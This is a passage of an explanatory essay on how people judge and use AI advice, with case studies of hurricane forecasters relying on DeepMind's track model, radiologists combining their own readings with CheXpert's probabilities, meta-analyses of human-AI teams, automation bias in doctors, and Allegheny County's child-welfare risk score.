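Forecasters explain each forecast in a short public discussion, so readers can see what they accepted and rejected. Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) placed the track between DeepMind's average and HCCA, a blend that weights models by their past performance. Its intensity forecast stayed close to HCCA, with slow strengthening to 70 knots after five days.

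Two days later Melissa was still a weak storm of 40 knots, and the models disagreed about its path. DeepMind's average track had jumped from the northeast side of the models' tracks to the southwest side, while two American regional models had moved north and east. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) reports that the forecaster moved the official track only slightly. But all 50 forecasts in DeepMind's ensemble showed Melissa becoming a major hurricane. The forecaster predicted 125 knots, about three times the storm's strength at the time, and noted that this agreed best with DeepMind.

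By 25 October about 40 of the 50 forecasts reached Category 5, which begins at 137 knots. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster Philippe Papin predicted a peak of 135 knots. He wrote "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. For the track, Papin gave weight to the DeepMind and European AI models because they had performed best that season, and discounted the GFS because its track forecasts had been too far east since the storm formed.

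Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, equalling the strongest Atlantic landfall on record. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart reports that the storm killed 93 people across the Caribbean, by preliminary figures, and that the centre gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, so Papin's reluctance did not last long. Official track forecasts for Melissa were about as good as DeepMind's or slightly worse, but official intensity forecasts beat every model up to four days ahead. The forecasters therefore seem to have improved on the intensity guidance by choosing which parts of it to accept.

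The discussions record the forecasters' stated reasons, which may not be all their reasons. Nobody recorded what they would have predicted without DeepMind, so it is impossible to calculate how much weight they gave its forecasts.

### The second season

In 2026 DeepMind's lead on tracks grew. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. On intensity the two were about equal, and HCCA did best. These figures come mostly from the Pacific's busy season. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, and it formed in October.

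That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Physics-based models had favoured a slower storm further west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. On 7 October the centre moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall a day or more too late. The analysis comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company. Its author, Hogsett, founded HurriLab after leaving the centre and had helped to bring in the models the analysis praises. Meszaros reports that the official forecast predicted intensity better than DeepMind's did.

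Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) puts the benefit at "an extra day of warning". A rough comparison using the 2025 figures gives smaller gains. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's two-day track forecast was about as accurate as the official 36-hour forecast, a gain of 12 hours, but there was no gain at five days. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day track forecast matched the accuracy of the official forecast at a little over three days, a gain of about 20 hours. The company's figure may rest on a different comparison or a later version of the model, but an emergency manager deciding when to evacuate should not count on a full extra day everywhere.

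### How a public record calibrates trust

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they relied too much on a model or ignored a good one. The second kind of feedback is rarer. A doctor who sends a patient home without intensive care never sees what intensive care would have done, but a hurricane forecaster can compare the official track with every rejected track. Cangialosi and colleagues compare models only on identical sets of forecasts, so a model cannot look better because it has no forecasts for the difficult storms.

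This feedback lets forecasters form more than a general impression of a model. Papin gave credence to the AI models' track predictions but forecast a lower intensity than DeepMind's most extreme one, and treated the GFS as unreliable for this storm. HCCA formalizes this approach: it weights each model by its past performance and corrects its known biases.

Forecasters want consistency from a model as well as accuracy. The centre tries to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth, because officials plan evacuations around them. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's early forecasts shifted far more erratically than the official ones, but its track errors for the storm were substantially lower. Lowry explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. A forecaster who moves only part of the way towards a better model's forecast may therefore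 be making a reasonable choice, which a measure of under-reliance based only on error would count as a mistake.

Interviews with forecasters elsewhere in the National Weather Service produced similar findings. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters, each about one of two new tools that predicted either severe hail or storm type. They asked about the tool's technique, training, inputs, performance and developers, and about the chance to explore its output. They concluded that forecasters judge a tool's trustworthiness over time, not when they first encounter it. Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between 2021 and 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting*. Most were tentatively open to AI, and the AI label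 did not put them off a product, but some worried that AI could replace them.

Both studies predate DeepMind's hurricane model and record what forecasters said, not how often they followed a tool. Hogsett's account is consistent with their findings. The centre's staff tested the AI models before using them, and Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust. Forecasters still want explanations, and Hogsett mentions continuing research on why a model produces a given answer, but the DeepMind model's record was enough for them to use it in the meantime.

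### Storms missing from the training data

The main objection to relying on AI for hurricanes is that an AI model learns only from the kinds of storm already on record. The equations in a physics-based model should still hold in a storm stronger than any recorded, but an AI model has no examples of one to learn from.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. They removed every storm of Category 3 or above from another version's data, and removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific for others. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

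All versions were about equally accurate on the world's ordinary weather, so an average score for everyday weather would not have shown how much they differed on strong storms. The version trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 ones, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

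DeepMind's success with Melissa does little to answer this objection about storms beyond anything in the records. Three days before landfall, most of DeepMind's ensemble forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5. The storm's peak winds of 190 miles per hour equalled the Atlantic record set in 1980, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. Melissa was rare, but 45 years of worldwide records contain many Category 5 storms, so a storm of that category was not new to the model. DeepMind's success is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found when they removed storms in one ocean from the training data.

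Physics-based models also struggle with extremes in practice. In 2025 the European physics-based model's five-day intensity forecasts had an error of 35.3 knots, barely better than the baseline's 37.3. The regional hurricane models did much better, which is a reason to keep them even in years when DeepMind's model beats them. Some AI failures may also be easier to fix than the experiment suggests. The European centre's AI model badly underestimated storm intensity in 2025, but Lowry reports that its developers have since added a correction that cut the error to a third when they applied it to that season's storms. A correction based on known storms may not work for an unprecedented one, though.

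The centre's forecasters protect themselves partly by using both kinds of model, which tend to make different errors. If DeepMind's model predicted a moderate hurricane and the regional models predicted a record one, a forecaster would know to investigate. Agreement among DeepMind's own forecasts would be less reassuring, because they could all reflect the same gap in training.

### Checking how sure a model is

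Researchers can check probability forecasts only in large sets, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was right. The forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages.

The centre does this for its own forecasters, who estimate the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. They made 664 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day chances were generally well calibrated, but that storms formed somewhat more often than forecast when the chance was 70 to 90 per cent. The seven-day chances were too low in the 10 to 30 per cent range, so a reader who knows this can treat a seven-day chance of 20 per cent as somewhat higher.

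Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30 per cent of disturbances become cyclones, a forecaster who gives every disturbance a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone distinguish the disturbances that will become cyclones from those that won't.

DeepMind's ensemble gave Hurricane Melissa about an 80 per cent chance of reaching Category 5, if each of the 50 forecasts counts equally. To check whether such probabilities are reliable, researchers would need dozens of storms with similar odds, but the Atlantic had only three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record.

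Forecasters also use ensembles to test how stable a forecast is. They run a model many times with small changes to the starting conditions, or to the model itself, and see how far the results spread. A wide spread means that small errors in today's measurements could change the forecast. On 25 October, DeepMind's forecasts for Melissa's position four days later ranged from Jamaica to the open Atlantic northeast of Cuba. Papin took this to mean that the timing was uncertain, even though the models predicted similar general paths.

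This measures confidence for one storm, which an average error cannot do. By contrast, forecasters draw the "cone" on the centre's public maps from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the past five years, so at three days in the Atlantic in 2026 the radius is 95 nautical miles whether a storm is easy or difficult to forecast.

An ensemble can be stable and wrong, so its spread needs checking too. HurriLab scored the Isaias forecasts with the fair energy score, which for a storm's position is

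score = average distance from the forecasts to the storm − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

Lower scores are better. Suppose an ensemble has two forecasts, 100 kilometres on either side of the storm's actual position. Their average distance from the storm is 100 and their distance from each other is 200, so the score is 0. If both forecasts are at the same point, 100 kilometres from the storm, the score is 100. The error is the same size in both cases, but the second ensemble has no spread to indicate it. DeepMind had the lowest scores for Isaias, followed by the European and American AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles scored much worse.

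### When a direct check replaces a record

People don't need an AI's track record when they can check its output directly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians could accept the result without knowing how often Claude is right or following the argument. They only had to be satisfied that the Lean statement expressed the real hypothesis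 and that the checking software was sound. Forecasters can't check a hurricane forecast this way, because nothing can prove in advance where a storm will be.

For many decisions, people have no record of the AI's past accuracy and no way to check its answer directly. An engineer who asks an AI whether a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for 10,000 years cannot wait to see if it was right. A government that asks whether a blockade would start a war may face that question only once, and will never see what the other choice would have led to. Intelligence analysts often never learn the outcome. In other cases a record exists but may not apply, as when a hospital buys a model that worked well on another hospital's patients. People can still ask for reasons in all of these cases, but they have no outcomes to test those reasons against.

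## Informativeness: radiologists given an AI's probabilities

An AI's output can be accurate but useless to someone who already knows what it contains. Many of the sepsis alerts in Michigan added nothing because doctors were already treating the patient. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a more promising case, in which an AI's predictions from chest X-rays were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists who received them. The radiologists moved their own predictions towards the AI's, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. The researchers first released these results in 2023 and have since revised the analysis.

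### X-rays, patient histories and an AI

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. For each patient, a radiologist moved a slider to give the probability of each possible finding, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and also gave a probability for each finding. It used only the image, not the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

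Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's history added, with the AI's probabilities added, and with both. Most saw different patients in each condition. In Vietnam, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

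Most of the findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital judged every case using the image and the history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases where the panel's judgement was clear.

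The table gives the effects for two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

| Measure | Effect of the AI's probabilities | Effect of the patient's history |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 18.3% smaller | No significant change |
| Distance from the panel's verdict | No significant change | 4.0% smaller |
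| Time per patient | About 4% longer | Longer |

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists and the AI each had information that the other lacked.

The AI's average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. It helped those who had been unsure before seeing its output, and harmed those who had already been confident that a finding was absent. About 48 per cent of all the radiologists did better with the AI.

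Distrust doesn't explain this well. The researchers had described the AI's record to the radiologists and shown them all 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16 per cent of the radiologists thought it inaccurate. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined the same radiologists on 15 findings, counting a judgement as right if it fell on the same side of 50 per cent as the panel's. Accuracy was 90.09 per cent without the AI and 90.61 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. This is plausible, since people who know when they are likely to be wrong know when to consult another source. However, the link was weaker in several of the paper's checks, and it does not show that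 teaching calibration would help.

### Combining two opinions

Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if the patient has the disease as if they don't. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The AI then gives an output that is eight times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. The new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a probability of 2 / 3, or about 67 per cent.

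This holds only if the two judgements are independent given the truth. The doctor's opinion must not help predict the AI's output among patients who have the disease, or among patients who don't. Two readers of the same X-ray will rarely meet that condition. In the experiment, radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction still gave higher probabilities when that prediction was higher, even among patients with the same verdict from the panel.

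Suppose the doctor and the AI rely on some of the same evidence. About 6 per cent of patients have the disease (odds of 1/16), and the doctor notices a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 0.25. The AI detects the same shadow, along with a faint texture that the doctor missed and that is twice as likely with the disease. Its output is therefore eight times as likely in patients with the disease, as before. But if the doctor multiplies the odds by eight, the shadow is counted twice. Only the texture is new, so the correct odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a probability of 33 per cent.

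In general, the doctor needs the likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to the doctor:

likelihood ratio = P(AI's output | disease, doctor's evidence) / P(AI's output | no disease, doctor's evidence)

This ratio can even fall below 1 when the AI's output looks like evidence of disease. Suppose that instead of the faint texture, the AI detects something that is half as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. Its output is then 4 × 0.5 = 2 times as likely in patients with the disease, and it displays a probability of 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for patients in general. A doctor who treats this as separate evidence will raise the estimate from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, when it should fall to 11 per cent.

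The last column of the table below uses an equation that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists' answers:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (likelihood ratio)^0.26

An ideal user would have exponents of 1 for both terms and use the likelihood ratio that allows for shared evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. They also seemed to treat the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, since the version of the equation that assumed independence fitted the data best.

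| What the AI's output reflects (doctor starts at 20%) | AI displays | Right answer | Treating it as independent | Fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only evidence the doctor lacks | 33% | 67% | 67% | 34% |
| The doctor's shadow, plus a sign of disease | 33% | 33% | 67% | 34% |
| The doctor's shadow, plus a sign against disease | 11% | 11% | 33% | 26% |

The AI displays 33 per cent in the top two rows, but the right answers are far apart, and the doctor cannot tell from the number which row applies. A radiologist who follows the fitted equation adjusts their estimate much too little in the top row. In the middle row the two mistakes happen to cancel, and in the bottom row the radiologist adjusts in the wrong direction.

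Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight never makes worse decisions for having seen its output, because they still move in the right direction. Double counting makes harm possible, so urging radiologists to rely on the AI more could backfire. In the bottom row, it would move them from 26 per cent towards 33, further from the right answer.

The experiment shows some evidence of the same error. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although an ideal combination of the two would have lowered them. The researchers did not preregister this part of their analysis, and the equation describes an average from which individual radiologists differed.

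Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how double counting changes the value of AI advice as AI improves. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. If the person and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If they share most of their evidence, a person with AI advice never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so the person should decide alone while the AI is weak and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. A radiologist and an AI reading the same image may be close to this last case.

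### The gain of an ideal user

People using an AI may score poorly because its output contained little they could use or because they used it badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, distinguish these explanations by calculating how much an ideal user would gain from the output. This user knows how often each output occurs with each outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

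added value = ideal user's result with the person's decisions and the AI's output − ideal user's result with the person's decisions alone

They illustrate the idea with an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. Someone with no other information should leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30 a day, since always carrying it would bring an average loss of 35. Now suppose a forecast identifies half the days as having a 50 per cent chance of rain and the rest as having a 10 per cent chance. An ideal user carries the umbrella on the riskier days, for an average loss of 25, and leaves it at home on the others, for an average loss of 10. The overall average is 17.5, so the forecast is worth 12.5 a day.

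A real commuter who has the forecast and still loses 25 a day has gained 5 a day, or 40 per cent of the possible gain. If the commuter could already tell the two kinds of day apart by looking at the sky, the forecast would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study in which thousands of people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the information available for the task, and people's unaided answers contained about 15 per cent. The answers of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30 per cent, so they did not use most of the information the AI could have given them.

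Agarwal and colleagues compared how an ideal user would revise an estimate after seeing the AI's prediction with how someone who treats that prediction as independent of their own would revise it, and sorted the radiologists' judgements by the difference. The average error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict, was 0.22 across the experiment.

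| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of judgements | Change in error, real radiologists | Change in error, ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All judgements, weighted by share | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

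By this calculation, an ideal user of the AI's probabilities would have cut the error by about a third, but the real radiologists gained nothing from them. The estimate of a third may be somewhat high, because it seems to include the benefit of correcting the radiologists' own badly calibrated probabilities, which using the AI better would not achieve by itself.

The panel's verdict is only an opinion, which might also matter. In a separate demonstration, Guo and colleagues used blood tests as the standard for a chest X-ray task and again found that AI models and radiologists' reports each contained information missing from the other.

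The same method can guide the choice of an AI. In an experiment on house prices, Guo and colleagues gave 421 people one of two AIs with nearly equal accuracy. The more informative AI used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. It cut people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the AI that used only features people could understand. This difference was small, but it grew when the display highlighted the features on which the more informative AI had information to add. Errors then fell by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 with a standard explanation and 5.96 with none. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would have information people lacked, so it is not yet clear how much this helps in a hospital.

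### People with AI against the better of the two

Like radiologists, other people often fail to improve on their AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

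Which of them was better made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
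| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is wrong. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people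 alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks were small, but the main pattern is the same in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

The comparison is hard to pass because it assumes that somebody knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better, which a hospital often does not. The experiments may also be unfair to people because they rarely gave participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were wrong.

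Explanations without such feedback were associated with clearly worse performance than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 results and its confidence interval includes zero. No study had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Still, the hurricane forecasters, who see every outcome within days, learned how far to rely on each model, while the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no chance to learn from outcomes.

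In practice, radiologists do change how they respond to an AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 per cent by the second year, though individuals still ranged from rejecting half to accepting nearly all. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patient deaths did not change. Rejections could have fallen because radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or because they had stopped checking it. Rejection rates alone can't show which, and deaths are too far removed from any one scan to settle it.

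### Doctors and language models

A language model might be more informative than a percentage, because it gives a doctor an argument as well as an answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports the best-known early test. Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases, and gave half the physicians OpenAI's GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median scores were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

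The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, and a poor question can get a poor answer, so they may never have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent. They may also have seen good suggestions and dismissed them. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither. The radiology experiment is easier to interpret on this point because everyone in the AI conditions saw the same predictions.

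Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a test of GPT-4 with 92 physicians deciding on patients' care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes the improvement in that trial as modest, and suggests that the benefits may be greater when doctors are trained in AI or the AI is built into the way they work. In a 2026 study summarised by M3 Global Research, OpenAI's o1-preview, by then an old model, working alone, included the correct diagnosis or something close to it about 80 per cent of the time, more often than the clinicians tested.

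Doctors may ignore good advice, but they may also follow bad advice, and some researchers have planted errors to study the second problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. About 70 per cent did. One group received sound advice and the other received advice with serious errors. AI-Rx, a newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that average scores were 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. If the other three cases were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by an average of about 23 percentage points.

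No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Training and free choice were not enough to protect them in this trial. The same team has since run a trial with a newer version of ChatGPT to test whether prompts to think before accepting its advice would help (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

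Wrong AI advice misleads inexperienced readers the most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

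In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants' accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, its advice would help on average as long as it was right more than about 26 per cent of the time, or about 42 per cent for students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. Almost any usable AI would exceed both thresholds. But an average gain can hide a dangerous loss, as it did for students, whose accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on the images that showed disease.

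### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

If people use AI advice badly, a hospital could assign each case to either a person or an AI instead of having them work on it together. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity. When the AI's probability was below 20 per cent, its advice improved the radiologists' judgements, but the AI alone was better still. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did better without seeing the prediction. The best plan is therefore to let the AI decide the cases where its prediction is confident and send most of the others to a radiologist who has not seen its output.

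How many cases should go to the AI and how many to radiologists depends on the cost of missing a finding. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without the AI. Compared with leaving every case to a radiologist, dividing the cases in the most accurate way would lead to fewer costly errors and save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

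A plan for ideal users would instead show them the AI's output in most cases and let the AI decide alone only where they would have agreed with it anyway. The argument for dividing the work therefore depends on how people use AI now, and it would weaken if training or feedback taught them to combine the evidence properly.

The calculation also depends on several simplifications. It considers one finding at a time, but a radiologist who looks for a cloudy lung may also notice a broken rib. An AI that rules out a cloudy lung therefore saves a reading only if something else rules out a broken rib. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists may judge cases differently if they know they receive only the hard ones. A cut-off of 20 per cent chosen at Stanford might also be wrong elsewhere, just as the Epic sepsis model needed a different threshold in each health system.

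Another risk is that nobody would notice if the AI got worse. A radiologist who reads every image might spot a run of missed findings, but if the AI clears images alone, there is no human reading to check its results against. A hospital could guard against this by sending a random sample of the cleared cases to radiologists, though this would reduce the saving.

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and others settle any disagreement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced one of the two. This halved the number of independent human readings and detected about as many cancers, but led to 38 per cent more disagreements to settle. Because the radiologist judges the image before seeing the AI's result, they cannot count the AI's evidence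 twice when forming an opinion.

The arrangement works only if the AI is good enough. In the paper's own cohort, the AI read first and a person who knew its result read second. Final accuracy was 80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent when both readers were human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. The second readers were still more likely to overturn a wrong result from the AI than a wrong opinion from a colleague.

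Keeping opinions separate until a rule combines them also helps with diagnoses in general. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than diagnoses from either alone, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes. Doctors in such a scheme don't have to judge how far to trust the AI, but somebody has to choose the rule, and it can be checked only against cases with a known correct diagnosis.

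## Fairness: risk scores for child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies in the United States investigate Black families far more often than white ones, so they have had to consider which families their errors affect. A hospital can leave that question out when it counts the diagnoses its doctors and AI get wrong. In child protection, an unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family that has done nothing wrong, and a missed case can leave a child in danger.

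In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, became the first place to give child-welfare staff an automated risk score for deciding which families to investigate. About 13.5 per cent of the county's people are Black, but about half of the reports it receives involve a Black child. The county has since shared its data with outside researchers, which many agencies are reluctant to do.

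### From a phone call to a score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses hundreds of pieces of information the county already holds about a family, such as earlier reports of neglect, jail records and use of public mental-health services. Allegheny County (2019) describes the tool's output as the likelihood that a child will later enter foster care. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the likelihood of "harm within two years". These outcomes differ because officials and courts decide whether to remove a child. A child can suffer harm without entering foster care, and a court can remove a child by mistake.

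The score runs from 1 to 20, and each step covers 5 per cent of the cases on which the developers tested the model. A score of 20 therefore means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5 per cent, not that removal from home is almost certain. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, found that agencies removed fewer than half of the children with the highest score. Staff see one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score.

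A call screener gathers information about the allegation and the family, forms a recommendation and only then runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse, so the score matters only for the remaining calls, which mostly concern neglect. The table shows the rules that the ACLU describes for those calls.

| Household | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from the default |
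|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | A high-risk notice | Investigate | A supervisor must approve |
| All scores 12 or below, and every child at least 7 | A low-risk notice | Do not investigate | No special approval |
| Any other | The score | None | |

The county still uses the tool and has revised it several times. The first version, which most of the research covers, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and used receipt of public benefits as an input. The second version dropped public benefits and added birth records.

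### Scores that a fault had made wrong

For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores based on false information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study what people do when an AI is wrong. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one shown. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

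The tool changed which calls workers investigated. They still investigated about 45 per cent of calls, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among calls whose correct score would have triggered the high-risk notice, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The call screeners did not follow the score blindly, though. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the others. Later visits by investigators who could not see the scores supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

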